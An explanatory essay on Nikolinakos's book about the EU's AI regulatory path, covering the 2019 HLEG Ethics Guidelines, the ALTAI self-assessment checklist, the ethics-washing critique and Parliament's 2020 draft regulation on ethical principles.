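# Nikos Th. Nikolinakos on the ethics framework behind EU AI regulation

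## Who Nikolinakos is and how his book tells the story

In 2019, the European Union had no law specific to artificial intelligence, only voluntary ethics guidelines. It adopted a binding law, the AI Act, in 2024. Nikos Th. Nikolinakos, a technology lawyer in Athens, describes the move from guidelines toward binding law in his 741-page book *EU Policy and Legal Framework for Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and Related Technologies* (2023). The book begins with a resolution on robots that the European Parliament passed in 2017 and ends with the draft Act as it stood in December 2022.

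### The author

Nikolinakos is managing partner of Nikolinakos & Partners, and his background is in telecoms and competition law. He studied law at the University of Athens and took a master's degree and a PhD at Edinburgh. Before founding the firm, he was general counsel of a telecoms operator and a senior in-house adviser to EETT, the Greek telecoms regulator. According to *Nikos Th Nikolinakos*, a Legal 500 directory profile whose text his firm supplied, he was also a senior draftsman when Greece and Cyprus wrote the EU's telecoms rules into national law. That experience is useful for a book like this, since he had already seen how rules agreed in Brussels become duties for companies.

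His first book, published in 2006, was on EU competition law in telecoms, media and IT. A second Springer volume, *Adapting the EU Civil Liability Regime to the Digital Age* (2024), deals with who must pay when AI or robots cause damage. The programme of the Delphi Economic Forum, a Greek policy conference, lists him as a speaker on what businesses have to do about cybersecurity and AI.

Nikolinakos is a practising lawyer whose clients have a stake in the rules. The Legal 500's *Nikolinakos & Partners Law Firm* lists Meta, X, Airbnb, Vodafone and AT&T among the firm's key clients. Nothing in the book's outline suggests that he argues their case, and the publisher says he also covers comments from consumer associations and civil society groups.

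According to Springer's description of the book, Nikolinakos considers it imperative that AI develop within a legal framework that promotes innovation and investment and also addresses the risks of certain uses. This is close to the EU institutions' own stated position. In a Council press release on the draft Act (*Council of EU*, 2022), the Czech minister Ivan Bartoš praised a "delicate balance" between boosting innovation and respecting fundamental rights. Springer also describes trust as a prerequisite for a "human-centric" approach, one that puts people's interests and rights first. The description credits this idea to the EU's ethical framework, so the idea is more safely read as his account of EU policy than as his own thesis.

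### What kind of document is which

Most of the documents in the story are not laws, and knowing what three EU institutions do helps tell them apart. The European Commission is the EU's executive. As *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) explains, it has a monopoly on policy initiative, so in practice new laws start with a Commission proposal. The elected European Parliament and the Council of the EU, made up of national ministers, then amend the proposal and have to agree on a single text.

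The 2019 Ethics Guidelines are what lawyers call soft law, meaning guidance from public bodies that influences conduct but is not legally enforceable. A company that disregards them commits no offence by doing so, though the same conduct may break another law.

A Parliament resolution is a formal statement of what a majority of its members want. Parliament cannot propose a law of this kind itself, but Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets it ask the Commission to do so. It did this for robotics in 2017 and for AI ethics in 2020. The Commission may decline, but it must then state its reasons, as EU Reporter's *Robots and artificial intelligence MEPs call for EU wide liability rules* (2017) notes.

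An EU regulation, such as the AI Act, is binding law in every member state without any further national step. Chambers and Partners' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a legal guide, notes that the Act applies directly in Greece and takes precedence over an AI statute the country passed in 2022. A directive sets out results that each state has to write into its own law. Greece, for example, needed a separate statute, Law 5160/2024, to give effect to the EU cybersecurity directive known as NIS2.

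EU legal texts open with recitals, paragraphs in which the lawmakers explain why they are acting. Parliament's resolutions have them too, and the first recital of the 2017 resolution mentions Frankenstein's monster and Prague's Golem. In a law, a recital helps courts interpret the articles that follow but creates no duty itself, so an ethical idea can bind somebody only if lawmakers put it in an article.

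The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights lists the rights protected under EU law, including dignity, privacy, data protection and non-discrimination. Since 2009 it has had the same legal force as the EU treaties. It binds the EU institutions, and member states when they carry out EU law. An ethics document based on the Charter therefore draws on existing law, even if the document itself is not law.

A "high-risk" AI system is one that a law or proposal, such as the AI Act, subjects to its stricter duties because of the harm its use could do. The Act's definition changed between drafts. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Council general approach on AI Act including quality of service requirements*, the Council's 2022 text covered systems that could harm people's health and safety or their fundamental rights. The Council also added a filter to exclude systems unlikely to cause serious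 violations of rights or other significant risks.

### The sequence in four parts

Nikolinakos arranges this material in order of time, in four parts and eight chapters. (The printed book counts its introduction as chapter 1. Some library catalogues do not, and their chapter numbers run one lower.)

Part I (chapters 1 and 2) covers the early initiatives, starting with the European Parliament's resolution of 16 February 2017, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*. Parliament's main worry was liability, because the existing rules may not identify a person who has to pay if a robot learns from experience and then injures someone. It also called for a "guiding ethical framework" based on the EU Charter and the four principles familiar from medical ethics: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (doing no harm), autonomy and justice. It wanted people to be able to get the reasons for any AI-aided decision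 that substantially affects their lives, and it wanted advanced robots to carry a "black box" recording the logic behind their actions. In an annex, it proposed a code of conduct for robotics engineers, a code for research ethics committees and model licences for designers and users.

Parliament wanted legislation on liability, and the summary published as the European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics* specifies a directive. The ethical code for engineers was to be voluntary. The book's main story, a move from soft law to hard law, is accurate for ethics, but Parliament was already asking for legislation on liability while the approach to ethics was still voluntary.

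The rest of Part I is largely about economic policy. Chapter 2 covers the Commission's April 2018 Communication on AI and then the 2018 Coordinated Plan with the member states. The Communication included an "appropriate ethical and legal framework" as one strand alongside industrial capacity and preparation for social and economic change. Nikolinakos spends 22 pages on the Plan and ten on the Communication's ethical and legal framework.

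The Commission turned to outside experts for the ethics. It called for applications on 9 March 2018, received nearly 500, and on 14 June announced the 52 members of its High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (HLEG). According to the European Commission's *Commission appoints expert group on AI and launches the European AI Alliance* (2018), they came from academia, business and civil society, and first met on 27 June. Business was well represented. Telecompaper's *EC launches AI Alliance, names 52-strong AI expert group* (2018) lists Google, IBM, BMW, Bosch, Bayer and Zalando, along with the European consumer organisation BEUC.

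The group was independent. Smuha (2019), in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, describes its two assigned products as ethics guidelines and recommendations on policy and investment. Its formal remit also included helping the Commission prepare legislative proposals, according to the register entry reproduced in EU Monitor's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). So the Commission had at least left open the possibility of legislation from the start, and the experts who wrote the voluntary guidelines could also advise on binding rules.

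Part II (chapters 3 and 4) covers the ethical framework itself. Chapter 3 explains the fundamental rights and four ethical principles that underlie what the HLEG called Trustworthy AI. Nikolinakos presents them alongside earlier work by the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies and the scientific committee of AI4People. Chapter 4 covers how to apply the principles in practice, through the seven requirements that the HLEG drew from them and the list of questions for checking a system against those requirements.

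Part III covers the move, in the words of its title, "from a Soft-Law Approach Towards a Legislative Process". Chapter 5 is about the Commission's 2020 White Paper, a consultation document on possible regulation, and chapter 6 is about the Parliament resolution of the same year, which contained a draft regulation on ethical principles. Part IV is about the emerging AI Act. After a short chapter 7 on the revised Coordinated Plan of 2021, chapter 8 works through the Commission's proposal and the changes that the Council and members of Parliament wanted.

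### Where the pages go

The contents list gives a fair idea of his priorities. The proposed AI Act takes up some 400 pages, more than half the book. The four principles take up about 42 pages, the seven requirements 15, the assessment list 18 and Parliament's 2020 proposal about 25.

In the ethics chapters, Nikolinakos spends far longer on the principles than on the requirements, which is perhaps surprising in a practising lawyer, since the requirements are the part a client could act on. The practical detail comes later. Human oversight, for instance, gets three pages as an ethical requirement in chapter 4 and eleven as a proposed legal duty in chapter 8, partly because he compares three institutions' rival wordings of the legal duty.

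He phrases several headings in chapter 8 as questions, which show better than the page counts where he saw the draft as unsettled. One is about whether people can complain directly to the authorities, and another is about testing high-risk systems in real-world conditions. The Council of the EU had an answer to both in December 2022: people could complain to the market surveillance authority, and developers could test in real-world conditions subject to safeguards. In a third heading, he notes that the high-risk category is limited to harm to health, safety and fundamental rights, asks about environmental and societal impacts, and names the principle of beneficence, which Parliament had put first in its list in 2017. His answer isn't clear from the heading, but it shows that he was comparing the draft law with the older ethical vocabulary.

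### From 2017 to 2024

The table lists the main steps. The dates for the guidelines and the checklist come from the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). *Council's Common Position on Artificial Intelligence Act* (Pingen, 2023) links the White Paper to the proposal that followed it.

| Date | Step | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| 16 February 2017 | Parliament passes its robotics resolution | Request to the Commission |
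| 25 April 2018 | Commission publishes its Communication on AI | Policy statement |
| 14 June 2018 | Commission appoints the HLEG | Advisory body |
| December 2018 | HLEG publishes draft guidelines and receives over 500 comments | Draft advice |
| 8 April 2019 | HLEG presents the Ethics Guidelines | Soft law |
| 26 June to 1 December 2019 | Organisations try out the assessment list | Voluntary pilot |
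| February 2020 | Commission publishes its White Paper | Consultation document |
| July 2020 | HLEG presents ALTAI, the final assessment list | Voluntary checklist |
| 20 October 2020 | Parliament passes its AI ethics resolution | Request, with a draft regulation |
| 21 April 2021 | Commission proposes the AI Act | Legislative proposal |
| 6 December 2022 | Council adopts its "general approach" | Negotiating position |
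| 14 June 2023 | Parliament adopts its amendments | Negotiating position |
| 13 March 2024 | Parliament votes for the agreed Act | Legislative vote |
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force | Binding law, with duties starting in phases |

The book ends at the Council's general approach. Nikolinakos gives about 19 pages to how the Council arrived at its text and 16 to the process in Parliament, and Springer describes the book as covering the position that Parliament "is likely to adopt". Parliament settled its position in June 2023, before the book came out on 7 July, so the forecast was already out of date. The comparison of amendments behind it is still useful as a record of what the committees and political groups wanted.

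His account therefore predates the final negotiations and the vote of March 2024, which Lin (2024), in *The Frontiers of Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, takes as a starting point. The gap matters most for the parts of the draft that were still changing, such as those on general-purpose AI, meaning systems usable for many different tasks. Chapter 8 covers these systems in about four pages. At that stage the Council wanted a later implementing act to specify how the high-risk requirements would apply to them. The final Act has separate duties for providers of general-purpose models.

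Nikolinakos has since written about the adopted law, though much more briefly. In a guide to Greek technology law in *TMT 2025*, Nikolinakos, Kouvelou and Spyropoulos (2025) describe a risk-based framework that sorts systems into unacceptable, high and low risk. They also write that the Act requires fundamental rights impact assessments for high-risk systems, meaning checks before use of how a system may affect rights such as privacy. The actual duty is narrower, because it falls on only some of the organisations using such systems. Readers who want a book-length treatment of the law as adopted need later work such as Panagopoulou (2025), in *The European Regulation on Artificial Intelligence*. Chapter 8 is more useful for working out why a given article of the Act reads as it does.

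## The 2019 Ethics Guidelines and the ALTAI checklist

The HLEG wrote the Ethics Guidelines for "AI practitioners", meaning people and organisations that develop AI, supply data for it or use it, but not consumers. By 2018 these practitioners had many ethical codes to choose from. Smuha, who coordinated the group at the Commission, explains that a single European text was meant to end the confusion this caused and turn abstract principles into steps a developer could take. The Guidelines therefore have three main chapters, which become more concrete as they move from rights and principles to requirements and then to a list of questions.

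### Lawful, ethical and robust

The HLEG defines trustworthy AI as AI that is lawful, ethical and robust, and all three are necessary. It must comply with the laws that apply to it and adhere to ethical principles and values. It must also be robust, both technically and in its social setting, because a system built with good intentions can still cause accidental harm.

The AI HLEG's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (December 2018) had only two components, technical robustness and "ethical purpose". The second combined fundamental rights, existing regulation, and core principles and values. Many commenters objected that this mixed up law and ethics. A company could conclude that obeying the law was just another voluntary value. The group set up a small legal task force to review the text and separate law from ethics.

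The Guidelines cover only the ethical and robust components of trustworthy AI. The experts assume compliance with the law and point out that many laws already apply to AI, such as the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation. They think ethics is still needed because laws can lag behind technology, diverge from ethical norms or be poorly suited to a particular problem.

Some critics also thought "trustworthy" was the wrong word, since people trust each other and not machines. The HLEG replied in the final text that the word covers the people and organisations behind a system as well as its software. This seems fair, since only people can meet several of the later requirements, especially accountability.

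### From rights to principles

The HLEG started from existing law. It picked out the five families of rights in the EU treaties and Charter most relevant to AI: human dignity; individual freedom; democracy, justice and the rule of law; equality, non-discrimination and solidarity; and citizens' rights, such as access to public documents. It also had a practical reason to start there, because its 52 members had to adopt the text by consensus if they could. Smuha describes the decision to build on fundamental rights as an important step towards common ground.

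The draft gives an example of how a right leads to a principle. Human beings have dignity, a worth that does not depend on their job or where they live. They should therefore be free to make choices about their own lives, which is the principle of autonomy. To choose, they need enough information, so developers should seek their informed consent. The group admitted that the reasoning is less linear than it looks, because values may often come before rights.

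In the final text, the HLEG links each principle to particular Charter rights. It links autonomy to dignity and liberty, the prevention of harm to physical and mental integrity, and fairness to non-discrimination, solidarity and justice. It links explicability to the right to an effective remedy, presumably because a decision nobody can explain is hard to challenge in court.

The group also had two earlier lists to work from, and Nikolinakos gives each a section before he reaches the HLEG's own. The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies (EGE), a panel that advises the Commission, issued a statement in March 2018 with nine principles:

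- human dignity
- autonomy
- responsibility
- justice, equity and solidarity
- democracy
- the rule of law and accountability
- security, safety, and bodily and mental integrity
- data protection and privacy
- sustainability

An EGE representative presented the statement at the HLEG's first meeting.

The other list came from AI4People, a project led by the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who was also a member of the HLEG. Floridi and colleagues grouped the EGE's nine principles and 36 from other documents under the four principles of medical ethics that Parliament had used in its 2017 robotics resolution. They added a fifth principle for AI, explicability, which covers both understanding how a system works and knowing who is accountable for it. The HLEG's draft adopted all five principles.

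The final Guidelines set out four ethical principles. Respect for human autonomy means that people who interact with AI must keep control over their own lives, so a system should not coerce, deceive or manipulate them without justification. Prevention of harm covers mental as well as physical harm and calls for extra care where one side has more power or information, such as between an employer and staff. Fairness has a substantive side, a just distribution of benefits and costs without unfair bias, and a procedural side, the chance to contest a decision and get redress. Explicability requires openness about what a system is for and, as far as possible, an explanation of its decisions to the people they affect. Where nobody can explain why a model produced a given output, its makers may have to offer other safeguards, such as audits.

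### What became of beneficence

Beneficence was the first principle in the draft guidelines, which labelled it "Do Good". AI systems were to improve individual and collective well-being, for example by creating prosperity or meeting the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. By April 2019, beneficence was no longer on the list of principles. Smuha counts it among the group's most controversial points and adds that members often did not divide by industry, academia and civil society on such points.

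One plausible reason for dropping the duty to do good is that it is much harder to apply than a duty to avoid harm. The makers of a spam filter can check whether it harms anyone, but it is less clear how they could show that it makes society better.

The idea partly survived one level down, in a new requirement on societal and environmental well-being, where the HLEG writes that AI should ideally benefit all human beings, including future generations. The word "ideally" makes this considerably weaker than the draft.

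The group also changed the draft's reference to Trustworthy AI "made in Europe", which commenters thought too narrow because people in Europe need protection from imported systems as well. Members argued until the last hour of their last meeting about artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine that could learn any intellectual task a human can. They could not agree on whether it was a real risk, and the final text has only a short passage on possible longer-term concerns.

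### The seven requirements

The principles are too abstract to build a product from, so the HLEG derives seven requirements from them in the second chapter of the Guidelines. The draft had ten, which the group reduced to seven mostly by merging. Only one of the seven has no obvious predecessor in the draft.

| Requirement in the final text | Main principle behind it | Nearest requirement in the draft |
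|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Respect for human autonomy | Respect for human autonomy; governance of AI autonomy |
| Technical robustness and safety | Prevention of harm | Robustness; safety |
| Privacy and data governance | Prevention of harm | Respect for privacy; data governance |
| Transparency | Explicability | Transparency |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Fairness | Non-discrimination; design for all |
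| Societal and environmental well-being | Fairness and prevention of harm | None |
| Accountability | Fairness | Accountability |

Human agency and oversight means that users should understand a system well enough to make their own informed decisions, and that a human should be able to step in. The HLEG distinguishes three arrangements:

- With a human in the loop, a person can intervene in every decision the system makes. The HLEG concedes that this is often neither possible nor desirable.
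- With a human on the loop, people can intervene while designing the system and then monitor how it runs.
- With a human in command, people oversee the system's overall activity, including its wider social effects, and decide when to use it, if at all.

A firm that uses software to screen job applications can have all three kinds of human oversight. A recruiter who can stop each rejection is in the loop, one who watches the pattern of rejections for signs of trouble is on the loop, and a director who can scrap the software is in command. The less oversight people can exercise, the more testing and the stricter governance the HLEG expects.

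Technical robustness and safety covers resistance to attack, accuracy, and results that others can reproduce. Developers also need a fallback plan for when something goes wrong, such as having the system hand over to a human operator before it continues.

The privacy and data governance requirement covers the data people supply and what a system infers about them. An organisation should check its data for errors and bias before training on it, and control who can access it.

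Under the transparency requirement, developers should document their data and methods so that others can trace why a decision went wrong. They should also explain decisions in terms that suit the listener and tell people when they are dealing with a machine.

The requirement of diversity, non-discrimination and fairness means that developers must remove unfair bias where they can. They should also make systems usable by people with disabilities and consult those whom a system may affect. The requirement of societal and environmental well-being covers people who never use the system, as well as energy use, jobs and democracy. The European Commission's summary of this requirement also includes other living beings.

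Accountability means that auditors can examine the algorithms, data and design, that staff can report problems safely, and that people who suffer harm can get redress. The HLEG wants independent audits to be possible for applications that affect fundamental rights.

The HLEG lists technical and non-technical methods for meeting these requirements. The technical methods include building legal and ethical limits into a system's design, explanation techniques, and repeated testing by varied teams. The non-technical ones include codes of conduct, standards, certification, training and regulation. The group does not say which methods would be enough for a given system.

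### Predictive policing and the trade-off procedure

The principles can conflict. The HLEG gives the example of predictive policing, in which police use AI to forecast crime. This may reduce crime, which serves the principle of prevention of harm. But it may also involve surveillance that intrudes on individual liberty and data protection, which conflicts with the principle of respect for human autonomy.

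The draft said there was "no set way to deal with such trade-offs" and advised bringing in an ethics expert. Commenters wanted more guidance, and the final text includes a procedure for handling trade-offs.

A police force that followed it would first identify the interests and values at stake, such as residents' safety and the privacy of the people being watched. It would then acknowledge the conflict openly and assess the risk to ethical principles, including fundamental rights. The system's overall benefits should substantially exceed the foreseeable risks to individuals. Whoever makes the decision must give reasons, document them, answer for the choice and keep it under review.

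The HLEG treats certain rights, such as human dignity, as absolute, so they cannot be traded off. If no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, the police should not go ahead with the system in that form.

The HLEG takes no position on predictive policing. Two police forces could follow every step of its procedure and reach opposite answers, because nobody has defined how much more benefit than risk counts as "substantially" more. The procedure does produce a written justification that outsiders can challenge if they can see it. Nikolinakos returns to the subject in his chapter on the draft AI Act, in a section on prohibited practices.

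### How ALTAI works

The third chapter turns the requirements into questions. The HLEG had planned to test the questions on a few use cases before publishing, but it had only nine months for the whole document and ran out of time. It published the list anyway and persuaded the Commission to run a pilot.

Over 350 stakeholders took part, according to the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) for self-assessment*. They could fill in an online survey, give an in-depth interview or post comments on the European AI Alliance, the Commission's discussion forum. The AI HLEG's *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* describes how the group used this feedback to shorten the list, cut overlapping questions and remove adjectives that were open to interpretation. The group also separated legal obligations from recommendations, which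 readers of the draft Guidelines had found hard to tell apart.

The final version, ALTAI, came out the following July as a document and a web tool. Before starting on it, an organisation should carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. The AI HLEG's *Fundamental Rights* page suggests four opening questions:

- Could the system discriminate against people, for example because of their sex, ethnic origin, religion, disability or age?
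- Does it respect the rights of the child?
- Does it protect privacy and personal data in line with the GDPR?
- Does it respect freedom of expression and assembly, or could it keep somebody from joining a protest or a union?

Most follow-up questions are about process. On discrimination, for instance, the organisation has to say whether it tests for bias during development and use, and whether it has a way to correct any bias it finds.

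ALTAI then has a section for each of the seven requirements. *Human Agency and Oversight*, an online guide, counts 19 questions in the section on that requirement. *EU High-Level Working Group Publishes Self Assessment for Trustworthy AI*, a post on the law firm blog Inside Privacy, gives examples from every section. Under robustness, developers have to say whether they have a procedure for results in which the system has low confidence. The section on societal well-being includes the question "Could the AI system create the risk of de-skilling of the workforce?" and the one on accountability includes "Did you ensure that the AI system can be audited by independent third parties?"

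The AI HLEG's *How to complete ALTAI* recommends that a mixed team fill in the list, including developers, lawyers, managers, procurement officers and the front-line staff who will work with the system. The answers to some questions only describe the system, others lead to recommendations, and for a third type the team rates its own compliance. At the end, the tool charts the self-assessed scores for the seven requirements and lists recommendations. Only the user sees these results.

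ALTAI has no pass mark, and nobody outside the organisation checks the answers. Organisations face no sanction for a bad result or for not using the list, and they can drop questions that they think do not fit their sector. The HLEG expressly declines to guarantee that a system assessed with ALTAI meets the seven requirements. In the draft Guidelines, it had mentioned a mechanism for companies to sign up formally, but Inside Privacy noted when ALTAI appeared that companies still had no certification scheme to show that they followed the list.

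The form of the questions is also a weakness. A team that answers yes to "did you establish a process" has shown that a process exists, but not that it works. The HLEG warned of this danger in its draft, saying that Trustworthy AI was "not about ticking boxes".

### ALTAI in use

Most research on ALTAI has looked at particular fields of application, as a review article also called *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* points out. In an early example from the car industry, *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI in the Context of Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems* (2021), Markus Borg and colleagues applied the list to a machine-learning system still in development. They found most of it applicable, but thought a supplier could disregard parts of the sections on human agency and transparency. They also thought a supplier could not settle the larger questions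 about society and the environment alone. They recommended versions for different stages of a system's life, adaptations for particular industries and less repetition.

More recently, AI-PROGNOSIS, a European research project on clinical AI, combined ALTAI with multidisciplinary reviews at checkpoints during development. By 2026 the exercise had exposed gaps in the project's priorities but had not resolved all the difficulties it raised. It involved only a few people in one project.

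Some evidence suggests that ALTAI gets a team to discuss issues it might otherwise miss. But a case study of a single project cannot show whether ALTAI makes the finished systems less harmful. To find out, researchers would need to compare systems whose makers used the list with similar systems whose makers did not.

### The charge of ethics washing

Critics use the term "ethics washing" for adopting ethical principles to avoid binding regulation. Ben Wagner had made the general argument in a 2018 essay, *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation*, and commenters raised it against the HLEG's draft.

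The best-known criticism came from Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher and HLEG member, who published an article called *Ethics Washing Made in Europe* in the German newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* on the day the Guidelines came out. Metzinger had worked on a set of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out, such as lethal autonomous weapons and state scoring of citizens. He wrote that pressure from industry members had weakened these to "critical concerns". He still considered the Guidelines the best text of their kind in the world.

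Smuha defends the process, arguing that no stakeholder group could impose its views because the members worked by consensus, and that none of them used their right to write a dissenting opinion. This only partly answers Metzinger, because a consensus rule also makes it easy for a determined minority to water down strong wording. If he was right, one would expect a softened text that everybody signed.

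Smuha has a stronger answer to the charge that ethics was meant to delay law, even allowing for her role in the project. The Commission had told the HLEG to write non-binding guidelines, so complaints about their status belonged with the Commission. The HLEG stated in the Guidelines that it did not intend them to replace or deter regulation. Existing EU law still applied to AI in the meantime, and nobody had declared a moratorium on new law. Smuha considers both ethics and law necessary, and sees the Guidelines as a starting point based on rights that the law already protects.

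The group's second report, the policy and investment recommendations published in June 2019, supports her. In it, the group called the Guidelines a first step that was "not enough". It urged the EU to consider mandatory traceability, auditability and advance oversight for AI systems that could significantly affect people's lives, and to explore binding rules on the critical concerns. That summer Ursula von der Leyen, the incoming Commission president, promised to propose legislation on the human and ethical implications of AI within her first 100 days in office.

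## The Parliament's 2020 proposal to turn ethical principles into law

Von der Leyen took office in December 2019, and within her first 100 days the Commission published a White Paper rather than a bill. This consultation document of 19 February 2020 set out what a law on AI might contain. Parliament went further that October, drafting a regulation article by article and asking the Commission to propose it.

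Nikolinakos discusses the Commission's White Paper and the Parliament's resolution together in Part III, whose subtitle describes them as setting out options for dealing with risks to fundamental rights and safety. Neither document was binding, but the Commission and Parliament were now working out what a law should require and who would enforce it, whereas the HLEG had advised developers on how to behave. He gives the White Paper about 70 pages, nearly three times as many as the resolution, which seems reasonable because only the Commission could turn its ideas into a legislative proposal.

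The White Paper proposed binding requirements only for high-risk AI. Grozdanovski and De Cooman (2022) explain in *Of Hypothesis and Facts* that a system counted as high-risk only if both its sector and its particular use were risky. The requirements covered training data, record-keeping, information for users, robustness and accuracy, and human oversight. The Commission also wanted special rules for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features. Most of this comes recognisably from the HLEG's seven requirements, but societal and environmental well-being is missing.

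The consultation drew 1,216 responses. About 37% of respondents wanted a new regulatory framework, 29% thought existing law might have gaps, and under 3% thought existing law was enough. They were more divided about concentrating on high-risk systems, which 38% favoured and 27% opposed. Because 63% gave no answer on the Commission's definition of high risk, the responses are weak support for any particular definition. Grozdanovski and De Cooman argue that the Commission based its 2021 proposal on a policy it had already chosen rather than on the evidence it had gathered.

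### Parliament's case for binding rules

Parliament makes its main argument in two recitals of the *Report with recommendations to the Commission on a framework of ethical aspects* (2020), which its Legal Affairs Committee sent to the full Parliament on 8 October. In recital Y, the committee writes that common ethical principles are "only efficient where they are also enshrined in law" and where somebody is responsible for checking compliance. In recital Z, it calls guidance such as the HLEG's principles "a good starting point" that cannot ensure fair conduct or guarantee people effective protection.

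Parliament's research service had collected some evidence for this view. Evas (2020), in *European framework on ethical aspects of artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies*, cites experiments in which reading ethics guidelines had no significant influence on software developers' decisions, and a 2019 study in which developers regarded ethics as impractical and distant from the problems they faced at work. This is decent evidence that guidance alone changes little, but it does not show that a law would do better. For that, Evas relies largely on the example of the GDPR, crediting much of its success to strong independent supervision.

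Public opinion only narrowly favoured Parliament's approach. In a 2019 survey, 51% of Europeans thought public intervention was necessary to ensure that AI was developed ethically. Support ranged from 77% in the Netherlands to 19% in Romania.

Parliament's proposal was to close gaps in existing law and leave sector-specific legislation unchanged. Parliament still preferred soft law where legislation would be premature.

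Parliament adopted the resolution on 20 October 2020 by 559 votes to 44, with 88 abstentions, according to its official summary, *Framework of ethical aspects of artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies* (2020). Parliament could only request the law under Article 225, since proposing it was up to the Commission.

Evas notes that under a 2016 agreement between the EU institutions, the Commission must answer each such request from Parliament with a formal communication. If it refuses, it must also respond to any analysis of what EU action would add. This helps explain why Parliament had an economic study ready.

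### What the draft regulation required

The committee's version of the draft has 24 articles, and the article numbers below refer to that version. It covers AI, robotics and "related technologies", along with their software, algorithms and data, if any part of them is developed, deployed or used in the EU. It places duties on developers, users and "deployers" (those who control how a system operates and benefit from it).

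Only a few duties apply to every system. Article 5 requires all AI to comply with EU law and respect human dignity, autonomy and safety, and anyone processing personal data must follow the GDPR. Article 17 requires everyone to follow governance standards and manage data properly, which includes checking the quality of outside data where feasible. The more demanding duties, in Articles 6 to 12, and the right to redress in Article 13 apply only to high-risk technologies.

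A bank that uses AI to decide on loans is a useful test case, because finance is on the draft's list of high-risk sectors and granting loans is on its list of high-risk uses.

Human control comes first among the proposal's requirements. Article 7 calls for "full human oversight at any time" and for a way to regain full control, if necessary by halting the system. The proposal does not define "full" oversight. If an employee had to review every application, the bank would lose much of the benefit of automation. Under a more practical minimum set in a recital, the bank must be able to shut the system down safely, alter or halt it, or return it to an earlier safe state.

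Article 8 covers safety and transparency. The bank would need basic cybersecurity, a fallback plan, and reliable and reproducible results. If the system could not avoid occasional errors, it would have to indicate how likely they were. Users would have to know that they were dealing with AI, and know its capabilities and limits. The system would also have to be "easily explainable". Elsewhere in the resolution, the European Parliament concedes that it is not always possible to explain why a model reached a particular result, so a strict reading of this duty could rule out some models altogether.

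The same article covers accountability. The bank would have to document its system to the highest possible standards, be able to show that it complied, and let the national authority audit it. Parliament also wanted authorities to see source code and data where strictly necessary, within the limits of data protection and trade secrets law.

Under Article 9, the system must be unbiased and must not discriminate. The forbidden grounds include criminal record, education and "economic status". The last would be awkward for a bank, since its lending decisions depend heavily on an applicant's economic situation. The bank could justify different treatment only if it had a legitimate aim and no less intrusive way of achieving it.

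Article 10, on social responsibility and gender equality, bars high-risk systems from interfering in elections, contributing to disinformation or widening the gender gap, and requires them to respect workers' rights. They must also promote "quality education and digital literacy", though it is hard to see how a loan-scoring system, for example, would do that. This requirement is about as close as the draft comes to the duty to do good, which the HLEG had dropped from its list of principles.

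The proposal makes the authorities mainly responsible for environmental sustainability. Under Article 11, they must assess how each high-risk system affects energy use, waste, carbon emissions and natural resources, and ensure that measures are in place to reduce and repair the damage.

Article 12 reserves remote biometric identification in public areas for public authorities. They may use it only for reasons of substantial public interest, and they must disclose the use to the public, keep it proportionate, and limit it in place and time. Article 13 gives people and companies a right to seek redress if a high-risk system harms them in breach of the rules. It does not specify who pays or how much. Parliament dealt with liability in a separate resolution, adopted the same day.

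### From risk assessment to certificate

Each member state would designate an independent public body as its supervisory authority. For the bank, enforcement would work like this:

1. The authority carries out a risk assessment, looking at the sector, the use and the severity of the possible harm. It takes the bank's own assessment into account but makes the decision itself.
2. If the system is high-risk, the authority checks it against Articles 6 to 12, using a method set out in binding EU guidelines. It goes on monitoring the system afterwards.
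3. If the result is positive, the authority issues a European certificate of ethical compliance.
4. If somebody later suspects a breach, such as a rejected applicant, the authority is the first point of contact and has to carry out a compliance assessment.
5. The Commission, or another EU body designated for the purpose, coordinates the national authorities so that they assess similar systems in the same way. The Commission also updates the lists of high-risk sectors, uses and technologies.

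The external check is the biggest change from ALTAI, which relies on self-assessment.

Parliament first wanted a new European Agency for Artificial Intelligence to handle the coordination. An amendment of May 2020, published by the monitoring site Parltrack (2020), replaces the agency with the Commission in the paragraph on the certificate. The committee's final text does not specify which EU body would do the work, though its explanatory statement still mentions setting up an agency.

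The list of what counts as high-risk has problems. It covers eight sectors: employment, education, healthcare, transport, energy, parts of the public sector, defence and security, and finance. It also covers 14 uses, from recruitment and grading students to automated driving and waste management. The list is "exhaustive and cumulative", so a system must have a listed use and belong to a listed sector. This sensibly leaves out a hospital's appointment scheduler, which has no listed use. However, it may leave out software that a political party uses to target voters, because political campaigns are a listed use but a party does not obviously belong to any of the eight sectors.

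Facial recognition in a supermarket raises a similar difficulty. Article 12 appears to forbid it, because it allows only public authorities to identify people remotely in public areas. But the article belongs to a chapter that covers only high-risk technologies, and neither retail nor biometric identification is on the high-risk list. Read literally, the ban would not apply to the supermarket, although the GDPR still would.

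The draft is also weak on sanctions. None of its 24 articles sets a fine or expressly bars a system from the market for lacking a certificate. Member states must take "all measures necessary" to implement the rules, so they could presumably add their own penalties, but these might differ between countries. This is hard to reconcile with recital Y, in which Parliament bases its case on enforceability. Some cross-references are also wrong. For example, the article on certificates relies on an assessment under an "Article 7bis" that does not exist.

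### What the certificate would certify

For high-risk systems, an ethics certificate would add little to a finding that the system is lawful. The authority would issue it after checking compliance with the duties in Articles 6 to 12, which would be legally binding once the regulation was in force, and would apply no further ethical test.

People would learn more from the certificate when a system is not high-risk, because its maker would have applied voluntarily and met standards the law did not impose. But an authority could certify compliance with only part of the regulation, so two systems with the same certificate might have passed quite different checks.

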